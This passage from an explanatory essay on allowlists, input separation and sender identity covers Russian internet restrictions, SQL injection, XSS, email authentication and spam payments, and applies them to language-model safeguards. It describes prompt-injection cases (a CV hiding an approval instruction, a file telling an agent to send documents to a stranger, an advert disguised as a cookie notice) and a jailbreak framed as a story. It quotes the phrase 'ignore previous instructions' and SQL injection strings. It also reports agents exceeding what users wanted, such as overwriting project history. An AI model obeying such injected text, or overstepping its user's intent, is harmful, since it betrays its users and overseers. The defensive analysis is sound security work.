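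The list has no single public version, and its entries differ by operator and region. A listed site may still fail to load. Aris writes that in late July the site of Sberbank, the country's largest bank, would not load on any of the four main mobile networks while restrictions were in force.

Whoever controls an allowlist can also set conditions for being on it. To be listed, Russian sites generally have to keep their servers in the country and turn away visitors who hide their IP addresses. Mediazona reports that banks were removed if they refused to install equipment that gives the security service access to their data. A denylist gives its owner less power over an ordinary business, which can usually stay off it by not doing anything forbidden.

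Some people have found ways to misuse Russia's list of approved sites. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) cites a source who told the business news outlet RBC that a site can register as an online shop and advertise VPNs once approved. Other sites share an approved site's internet address, because hosting companies often put many customers on one address. The ministry has asked these companies to move approved sites to separate blocks of addresses.

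The economic cost is large but hard to attribute. OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) cites a preliminary estimate that connection problems cost Moscow businesses about 1 billion roubles ($12.5 million) a day in March. Small firms suffered most because they depend on online services and can't adapt as fast as large ones. But the estimate covers the loss of mobile internet in general, and a list of permitted sites presumably made that loss smaller than it would have been in a total shutdown.

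The traffic figures suggest that many users found another connection. The security news site SecurityLab (2026) reported that mobile data use in the second quarter of 2026 was 6 percent lower than a year earlier, while people in the industry estimated that it would have grown by about 15 to 17 percent without the restrictions. Fixed-line traffic rose by 55 percent and outgoing voice calls by 27 percent. Aris quotes a steeper fall in mobile data for one operator, SberMobile, of 22 percent over the first half of the year. Its customers may not be typical, so the figure for all networks is the better guide.

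The Russian case shows that a government can run default deny on a very large scale if it is willing to accept harm to legitimate users. A company whose customers can leave has much less freedom to do so.

### What an operator can list for a language model

Suppose a railway company wants an assistant that discusses only timetables, tickets and lost property. The company can easily list these topics, but a program can't look up a question's topic the way it looks up a file's fingerprint, so it needs a classifier to decide whether each question belongs to a permitted topic. Default deny still helps, because the assistant can refuse when the classifier is unsure, and a customer who wants a recipe can get one elsewhere. But an attacker can disguise a request as a railway question, for example by asking for a story in which a ticket inspector explains how to make a bomb.

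The company can remove most of that risk by writing the answers in advance and using the model only to choose among them. Whatever a user types, the worst result is then the wrong prepared answer. However, the assistant can't help with anything the company didn't foresee.

Fixed output formats give similar protection to programs that use a model's answers. Suppose a model sorts incoming complaints into five departments, three levels of urgency and two languages. There are 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 possible outputs, and an ordinary program can reject anything else. A person can check in advance that none of the 30 does serious harm. Hidden instructions in a complaint might still cause the model to mark it as urgent, because the format doesn't ensure that the model chooses correctly. A free comment field would remove most of the protection, since the model could write anything there.

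An allowlist is unworkable for open-ended conversation. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000^10 = 10^40 strings of ten words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list. An operator could list broad categories, such as school chemistry or fiction, but harmful requests can fit those categories too. A person or program then has to judge what each message means, so the allowlist becomes a classifier that blocks when in doubt. If it blocks too often, the model can no longer answer unexpected questions, and answering them is the main reason to use a language model.

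An agent's tools are much easier to list, because the operator decides which ones exist. An agent whose only tool reads a calendar can't send email, however an attacker words the instructions. The guarantee is weaker for tools that accept free text. For example, an agent that can only fetch web pages can still leak a password by putting it in the web address it requests, because the site's owner receives that address.

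Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an allowlist of this kind. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, may always use certain tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. In auto mode, it may also edit files in the user's project folder, since the user can review and undo those changes. A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

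Users can add their own permanent permissions, but auto mode ignores those that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket permission for Python. It identifies them using a list of dangerous permissions, which is itself a denylist. Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete, and Chen and Lin found a command missing from auto mode's list.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere, and 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example,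 a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may not expect it to overwrite the project's history.

### Asking the user about everything else

A default deny system can also ask the user about each unlisted action. The user can approve anything legitimate that the list lacks, so this can combine the safety of a short allowlist with the flexibility of a long one, but only if the user reads the requests.

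Anthropic reported in its description of auto mode that users approved 93 percent of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had reached 97 percent by August 2026. A high rate doesn't in itself prove that users are careless, because most of the actions an agent proposes are safe, and an attentive user would approve those too.

Anthropic therefore tested what people do when a request is plainly dangerous. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on programming tasks, without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the program replaced the text of an ordinary request with a dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session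 but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if approving had become a habit.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was about to make the classifier the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the gap is very large. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while only six testers refused a command that the classifier allowed.

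Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People who tire of the questions also widen the allowlist until the questions stop, which turns default deny into something close to default permit. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that permits shell commands. Anthropic found that 5 percent allowed every command and another 43 percent allowed tools such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off.

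People might answer more carefully if they were asked fewer questions. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted. But they suggest that people do read plans, perhaps because plans are written in ordinary language and come before the work starts. For high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

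## Keeping instructions separate from data

An allowlist of tools limits what an agent can do, but a stranger's text can still influence how the agent uses those tools. Programmers faced a similar problem when websites began passing visitors' text to databases. Their solution doesn't require a list of harmful or harmless text.

### A database command with a blank in it

Many websites retrieve their records with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website asks for a customer's surname and pastes it between the quotation marks in this command:

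```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'
```

The database returns Smith's orders. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a surname, and the command becomes:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

In this attack, called SQL injection, the apostrophe after the x ends the surname, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every order meets the condition, and the attacker receives them all.

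The shop could delete apostrophes, but then a customer called O'Brien couldn't find her orders. It could instead double each apostrophe, which is the SQL notation for an apostrophe inside text. That works here, but it fails in a command that looks up an order by its number, because numbers have no quotation marks around them. There the attacker can type `17 OR 1=1`, which contains no apostrophe. The right treatment depends on where the text will end up. In a large program, one team may store text that another team pastes into a command years later. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, an account of Google's methods, describes how even experienced programmers lose track of which rules someone has already applied to a string.

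A parameterised query avoids the problem. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the surname separately:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
```

The command's structure is fixed, and the database uses the surname only as a value to compare with its records. If the attacker types `x' OR '1'='1`, the database searches for a customer with that surname and finds none, while a search for O'Brien returns her orders. This removes the false negatives and the false positives at once, which no adjustment to the character filter could do.

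SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, according to David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). David C credits better methods and default settings, which came only after a decade of break-ins.

The flaw survives because databases still accept commands that a program has pasted together, so one old query can leave a large product vulnerable. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to steal data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) and the FBI responded with a joint alert, pointing out that manufacturers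 were still shipping products with the flaw two decades after the flaw and its remedies had become widely known.

Google's internal tools for one of its main databases prevent SQL injection by refusing ordinary strings as commands and accepting only a special type of value. Programmers can build that value from text in the program itself or from other trusted sources, but not from anything a user typed. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* calls SQL injection "essentially a nonissue" in the company's internal code.

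### Scripts in web pages

Web pages have a similar flaw, which allows an attack called cross-site scripting (XSS). Wang, Bangert and Kern's *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* describes a search page that displays the visitor's search term, which it takes from the page's address. An attacker writes a link to the page in which the search term is web code containing a script, and persuades somebody to click on it. The victim's browser can't tell that the script came from a stranger, so it runs the script with the site's own privileges. The script can then read the victim's private data on that site.

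Browser makers first tried filters. Chrome's XSS Auditor, introduced in 2010, looked for scripts in a page that also appeared in the browser's request for it, since somebody might have planted them in the link. It then disabled the script or blocked the page. According to The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*, it didn't try to catch scripts that an attacker had already stored on the site or that the page's own code inserted, as in the search example. text/plain's *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (2018) adds that attackers could test their scripts against the browser before using them, and that even Chrome's updates were six weeks apart.

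Google's engineers proposed removing the Auditor in July 2019. Sepez (2019) wrote in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* that "bypasses abound" and that the Auditor broke some legitimate sites. Its false positives had also become a security flaw. Eric Lawrence explained in the same discussion that an attacker could put a guess about a private page's contents into a request and confirm the guess if the Auditor blocked the page. Google disabled it that August. The makers of WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari, kept their version until 2021, when Fulgham (2021) described its benefit in *Intent to Remove* as "small (perhaps nonexistent)".

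Another defence was the content security policy, in which a site gives the browser an allowlist of other sites it may load scripts from. Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, examined 26,011 different policies from about 1.7 million web hosts and found that 94.68 percent of those that tried to restrict scripts were ineffective. Most failed for simple reasons, such as permitting any script written directly into the page, which is what many attackers insert.

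The stricter policies often failed because they listed unsafe domains. Of the 15 domains that sites most often listed as sources of scripts, 14 hosted something an attacker could misuse. For example, some services send data wrapped in a command whose name the requester chooses. An attacker can replace the name with a harmful command, which the service sends back as a script from a permitted domain. Like the allowlist entry for Python, an entry for such a domain admits much more than its author intended. Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody could realistically maintain a secure list for a complex site.

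They recommended nonces instead. Each time the server sends a page, it generates a random value, the nonce, includes it in the policy and attaches it to every script that belongs on the page. The browser runs only scripts that carry the nonce. An attacker who inserts a script can't guess the nonce, so the browser ignores the script, whatever it contains. They also proposed letting a trusted script load other scripts, so that programmers have less of an existing site to rewrite.

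Trusted Types, a browser feature that Google's engineers proposed, works earlier, when a page's code is about to treat a string as web code. The browser then rejects ordinary strings and accepts only values from functions that the site's developers have approved. Google's compilers, which check and convert code before release, also reject unsafe operations.

That compiler check depends on a denylist of dangerous browser functions, which Wang and colleagues compiled by hand from the published specifications. The list avoids most of the problems of a list of spam words because official documents define nearly all the functions, and because it guards against mistakes by fellow developers rather than adversaries looking for gaps. They concede that it can't cover every undocumented quirk of every browser.

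About a decade before *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* appeared, each of Google's large web applications had tens of XSS flaws a year. The yearly total across all applications built on the newer frameworks is now in the low single digits, and some of those flaws come from old components that programmers haven't yet converted. Security Boulevard's *Google fights DOM XSS with Trusted Types* (2021) reports that more than 130 services using Trusted Types had had no flaws of the kind in the search example since 2019. These are Google's own counts, and they include only flaws that somebody found. They also don't isolate the effect of Trusted Types, because the company changed several things at once. A developer can still approve a faulty function, as a researcher warned in an interview with PortSwigger, a web security company.

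### Why a language model has no blank to fill

A language model reads the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page an agent has just opened as one sequence of tokens. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that tells a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply.

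Prompt injection resembles SQL injection and is named after it. David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar cure exists. ITPro's *FBI and CISA say it’s time to delete SQL injection flaws* points out that SQL doesn't clearly distinguish commands from data. But a database can accept a value separately from the command and will never execute it. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C therefore thinks that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

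Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions inside marked data, or put tags around text from outside. These methods help. David C recommends some of them but warns against blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase them endlessly. That argument doesn't prove that training can never make a model reliable, but the protection is a tendency the model learned from examples, and an attacker can search for exceptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which attackers got past a combination of two such training methods every time. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, said in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models had become better at telling instructions from data but were "still very, very far from being reliable".

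David C suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that a stranger can always get it to misuse its powers. The designer should therefore use ordinary software to limit those powers. One simple rule is that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. Under this rule, a model that reads mail from anyone could summarise it but couldn't send files from the user's computer.

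### Six ways to build the line outside the model

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into six designs. In all of them, untrusted text that an agent has read must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The table shows the weaknesses that remain in each design.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
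|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | Get the wrong action chosen, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only, say, yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
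| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Falsify the information that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program, which then calls tools and other models | Falsify the information the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

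Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices among some files and email them to the accounts department. One file might contain an instruction to send other documents to a stranger, and an ordinary agent might follow it. In the map-reduce design, the model that reads this file can only report whether it is an invoice. At worst, the instruction makes the model misclassify the file as an invoice, which the file's author could also have achieved by writing a fake one.

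Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that such an agent can't do arbitrary tasks. They doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend designing each agent for a narrower job.

### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in March 2025, is the best-known attempt to keep more of the flexibility. It builds on the dual-model design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains CaMeL with the example of a user who wants an assistant to look up Bob's address in the latest email and remind Bob of a meeting the next day.

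1. A privileged model receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the last email, has another model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address.
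4. The interpreter stores the address under a name, so the privileged model never sees it. The address inherits the email's labels, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. It sends the reminder if the recipient is a known, trusted address. Otherwise it can block the action or ask the user.

If the email contains a hidden order to delete the user's files, the order has no effect, because no line of the program deletes files. So far this resembles a parameterised query, with the program as the command and the email as the value. But the email could trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address, and Willison's original design would then have sent the message there. CaMeL's labels and policy are meant to stop this.

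Somebody has to write and update those policies. Willison, who has worked on software security for two decades, says he struggles with such rules himself and is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about them.

The privileged model also has to write its program without seeing what the tools will return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, found that the agents did reasonably well only after the researchers had described the exact format of every tool's output. These descriptions have to be written only once for each set of tools. A request such as "do everything on the list in this email" is harder to handle, because the plan itself depends on untrusted text.

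### What the separation costs

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, with prompt injections planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks with "comparable task performance". Kolluri and colleagues, however, report that CaMeL and similar designs reduce task completion by up to 30 percent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence.

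Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents is unfair because it counts what a protected agent completes without help but lets the unprotected agent take any action. In practice, agents such as GitHub Copilot Chat in Microsoft's code editor ask the user before doing anything that could cause damage. A protected agent needs to ask only when an action doesn't satisfy the policy.

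They therefore counted the approvals that agents needed on AgentDojo. One agent, FIDES, resembles CaMeL but plans one step at a time and can choose to read untrusted text, after which it needs approval for consequential actions. Their own agent, Prudentia, is also given the policies and can plan around them. The table gives average results with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
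|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same agent with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But if the user misses an instruction hidden in the email, vouching for the email gives that instruction the same authority as the user's own.

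The security result on AgentDojo assumes that users would notice and refuse any dangerous action they were asked to approve. Kolluri and colleagues didn't test this with real users, and the assumption is hard to accept because most people in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

A second test, WASP, avoids this difficulty. Attackers plant instructions on copies of Reddit and the programming site GitLab. These instructions diverted an ordinary agent from its task in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. However, the agents only had to post a comment or vote for a post, which Prudentia could do without reading any untrusted text.

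Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo. On a test of ordinary computer tasks, the protected agents kept up to 57 percent of the leading models' performance.

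An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent followed the branch for closing cookie notices and clicked on the advertisement, which took it to the attacker's site. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but it's hard to write one that allows only safe clicks, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

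*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a program that checks every path through a CaMeL plan before it runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, the program can reject a plan that lacks the approval step and report to the model which path breaks the rule. CaMeL alone would detect the violation only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after hours of work. The program can also reject some safe plans, because it assumes loops can run any number of times.

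Using only part of CaMeL may do little to stop attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version that kept an ordinary agent and checked its shell commands against a policy based on the user's request. The attacks succeeded about as often as before. The result applies only to that adaptation, but it fits Chen and Lin's finding that one command can often replace another.

### When the harmful request comes from the user

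CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all treat the user's request as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues exclude jailbreaks because the harmful instruction in a jailbreak comes from the user the agent is supposed to obey. If a user asks for a thousand fraudulent emails, the privileged model may refuse because of its training, but separating instructions from data gives it no further reason to. If the model does write the plan, the interpreter can confirm that every step comes from the user's request. Parameterised queries have the same limit. They prevent a shop's customers from rewriting its database commands, but they don't stop an employee from writing a command to delete all the orders.

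The user's own prompt can also contain someone else's instructions, for instance if the user pastes in text from a web page without noticing them. Context minimisation can limit the damage by removing the prompt before the model writes its reply. But if somebody asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, there is no outside text to isolate, so a safeguard has to evaluate the request or the answer.

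## Acting on the sender: identity, reputation and payment

A safeguard that checks only the request has to treat a security specialist and a thief alike if they type the same words. Email providers met this problem much earlier. A fraudster can copy a bank's message word for word and change only the link, so the text does little to distinguish the fake from the original. The senders are different, though, and providers gradually built ways to check who sent a message.

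### Three checks on one message

DNS blocklists identify a sender by the address of its machine, but recipients know a company by its domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. Email's designers included no check on the domain in the "From" line. Providers now check it using SPF (Sender Policy Framework), DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) and DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance).

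Suppose a bank that owns the domain bank.example emails a statement to a customer from a machine at 192.0.2.10.

1. The bank's machine connects to the customer's mail provider and gives a return address for failed deliveries, also at bank.example. The customer normally sees only the "From" line, which is separate.
2. For SPF, the provider looks up bank.example in the domain name system and finds the bank's published list of machines that may send its mail. The list includes 192.0.2.10, so the message passes.
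3. For DKIM, the provider checks a digital signature that the bank's machine added using a secret key. The bank publishes a matching public key in the domain name system. The signature is valid only if the signer had the secret key and nobody has since changed the signed parts of the message.
4. For DMARC, the provider compares the domain in the "From" line with the domains that passed the other two checks. At least one has to match.

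A fraudster who owns thief.example can put bank.example in the "From" line, use a return address at thief.example and sign the message with thief.example's key. The message passes SPF and DKIM, but only for thief.example, so it fails DMARC. In a published policy, the bank can ask providers to deliver such messages anyway, treat them as spam or reject them.

The SPF list is an allowlist, and it is much easier to maintain than most because each domain's owner lists only their own machines. It still causes some false positives. If the customer forwards mail from one account to another, SPF fails because the forwarding machine isn't on the bank's list. The DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, but it becomes invalid if a mailing list adds a line to the bottom of each message.

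DMARC's designers published it as an informational document in 2015. In May 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, put a revised version on its standards track as RFC 9989, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Levine and Herr, 2026). Most existing set-ups keep working, according to SIDN's *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security*. One addition lets a domain owner set a separate policy for subdomains that don't exist, such as refunds.bank.example, which a fraudster might invent.

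None of this shows that a sender is honest. The fraudster can register bank-refunds.example, set up all three checks correctly and pass every one.

### Gmail's rules for bulk senders

Verification makes it possible to hold a domain responsible for its mail. If anyone can write bank.example in the "From" line, a complaint about a message that appears to come from that domain may be about a forgery. Once the provider can discard forgeries, the remaining complaints fairly reflect what the domain's owner sends.

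Gmail uses such a record. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced rules for anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Since February 2024, these senders have had to set up SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy and let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click. They must also keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam under 0.3 percent, or fewer than 15 reports per 5,000 messages. Gmail can apply that limit without analyzing the text, because recipients decide what counts as spam.

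Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* closes some ways around the rules. All subdomains count towards the same total, and a domain that reaches the threshold once is permanently a bulk sender. New domains face faster enforcement. A sender whose spam rate goes above the limit can't get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below it for seven consecutive days. In November 2025 Gmail began enforcing the rules more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections.

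Gmail had already started requiring some form of authentication from all senders in 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages its users received then fell by 75 percent, according to Kumaran. Google later reported a 65 percent reduction in 2024 under the bulk-sender rules, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages. The 2024 figures come from a Forbes article cited in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells authentication services.

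Both figures count unauthenticated mail, not spam. The count falls when a shop sets up DKIM and keeps sending the same newsletter, and also when a spammer sets up DKIM. Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023, so 265 billion is equal to about 18 days of blocked mail.

Valimail reports that most email marketers chose the minimum DMARC policy that Google requires. This policy asks providers to take no action against messages that fail the DMARC check, so forgeries of those companies' mail may still arrive.

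### Who gets paid for spam

A spammer who ruins one domain's reputation can register another, and in 2010 domains cost less than a dollar each in bulk. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for something that spammers couldn't replace as easily. From August to October 2010 they gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam and visited sites on the domains behind 98 percent of them. They focused on shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and traced these to 45 sales programmes. A programme typically supplies the shop's design, takes the payments and arranges delivery. Independent spammers advertise the shop for a commission, usually 30 to 50 percent of each sale.

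One purchase from a spam email involved many businesses. On 27 October a network of hijacked computers delivered an email advertising Viagra. The link used a domain registered with a Russian company, with a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later a package arrived from Chennai in India.

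The researchers attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised and 56 went through to final payment. With help from the company that issued their cards, they identified the bank that received the money in each case and found only 13 banks. When they weighted the programmes by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the goods.

That percentage is a share of spam rather than of sales, so a programme with little advertising might still sell a lot. It is also based on the assumption that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, though the test purchases revealed only two exceptions.

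Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the domains. But spammers could move to another registrar cheaply, and a thousand hijacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10. Replacing a bank account for card payments was much harder, because a new one took days or weeks to arrange and few banks would knowingly accept spammers.

Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks could refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. This would be a denylist, but a modest number of test purchases could update it faster than spammers could find new banks. In four more months of orders, the researchers saw only one bank beyond the original 13.

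### Closing the payment accounts

Card companies and brand owners soon tried something similar. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and manufacturers began to complain about individual accounts. A manufacturer would order a counterfeit of its own product from a shop, and the card network would use the payment to trace the shop's bank. The bank then had to deal with the account or risk a fine.

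To measure the effect, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked for about two years 40 programmes selling medicines and pirated software. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints. In nearly every case, the account complained about stopped appearing in their orders within 30 days.

Accounts also closed for other reasons, so the researchers compared what happened after accounts with and without complaints went out of use.

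| What happened next | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| The programme took payment through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| The programme took payment through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints often forced a programme to change banks, but there is little sign in the table that they stopped programmes from taking payments. The results differed between software and medicines. Among software sellers, 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints were followed by no further successful order, compared with 8 of the 44 that drew none. For medicines, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141. These numbers are small, and some orders may have failed only because a shop had recognised the researchers.

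Even a successful move was expensive. Banks commonly hold back 10 percent of a risky customer's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A programme that lost its account could also lose this money, often more than $1 million.

The software sellers did worst because one large manufacturer began pursuing all of them in November 2011 and complained again each time one opened a new account. Within days, a programme called OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for such software. Two programmes kept their banks by dropping that manufacturer's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand.

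Pharmacies faced less systematic pressure and had more time to adapt. To avoid trademark complaints, some replaced the name Viagra with the chemical name "sildenafil citrate", which also gets past a word filter. Others disguised their payments. Card networks use a code for each type of business, and in 2010 close to 90 percent of the pharmacies' payments had the correct code. By the last two months of the study, nearly 70 percent had a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries.

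The sellers also began screening customers. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned buyers to confirm orders, and some demanded a scanned identity document or a prescription. They also refused cards from particular issuers, so the researchers had to get cards from several issuers. By 2016, payment processors for counterfeiters were sharing denylists of suspected test buyers (McCoy 2016). These lists had false positives too. One advertiser complained that sales to new customers had fallen to zero since his programme began asking for photo ID, and another said that only about 10 percent of his orders were completed.

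McCoy and colleagues conclude that payments are the best place to attack this business, and their evidence is strong for pirated software. But they measured accounts and orders, not how much spam people received. The method also works only against spammers who need to accept card payments, which excludes those who send phishing messages to steal passwords.

### What an AI company can do with an account

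A company that runs a language model starts out knowing more about its users than a mail provider knows about an unfamiliar sender. Its users generally have accounts, many pay by card, and the company can compare an account's requests across conversations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team for this work that includes enforcement and threat intelligence specialists as well as engineers.

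The simplest measure is to close accounts. Suppose each attempt to get past a filter has an independent 1 percent chance of success. If the company closes every account after ten blocked attempts, each account gives the attacker about a 10 percent chance, so the attacker needs about ten accounts on average to succeed once. Closing accounts is therefore a serious obstacle when each new one requires a different person's passport, but hardly matters when a new email address is enough.

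But an automatic rule of this kind would also close innocent accounts. If the filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of innocent prompts, an honest user reaches ten blocks after about 1,000 prompts. Anthropic's probe-based classifiers refused 0.05 percent of traffic. At that rate, an honest user would reach ten blocks after about 20,000 prompts, which a busy programmer's agent could still send. The company therefore has to consider both how often an account triggers the filter and what its user was asking for.

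Rate limits, which cap how much an account can use the model in a given time, slow down attacks that need many questions. At 100 questions a day, the 16,000 needed to extract a page one binary digit at a time would take 160 days. Reviewing an account's conversations together also helps against mosaic prompts, because the separate requests may look suspicious as a group. The attacker can respond by spreading the requests over several accounts.

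Identity checks make those extra accounts harder to get. OpenAI announced such checks in April 2025 for organisations that use its models through their own software. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that each identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. One person could therefore verify about four a year. OpenAI had recently said it would remove accounts in China and North Korea that it believed were being used for surveillance and influence operations. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check verified the organisation and not the people using its account.

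### Verified access for security work

Companies can also use identity to permit requests they would otherwise refuse. The students in the cyber-defence competition could only claim permission in their prompts, and an attacker can make the same claim. A company that has checked, outside the conversation, who a user works for and what they do has much better evidence, and can loosen its safeguards for that user without loosening them for everyone.

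OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check and later added more levels, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* that the programme is now called Daybreak and that its current Blue and Red levels date from August. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three levels of access that replaced the company's single level in October. The table sets out both companies' rules as of late 2026.

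| Level | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attempts to break into systems, developing attacks to test defences |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue |
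| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Much the same as Daybreak Red |
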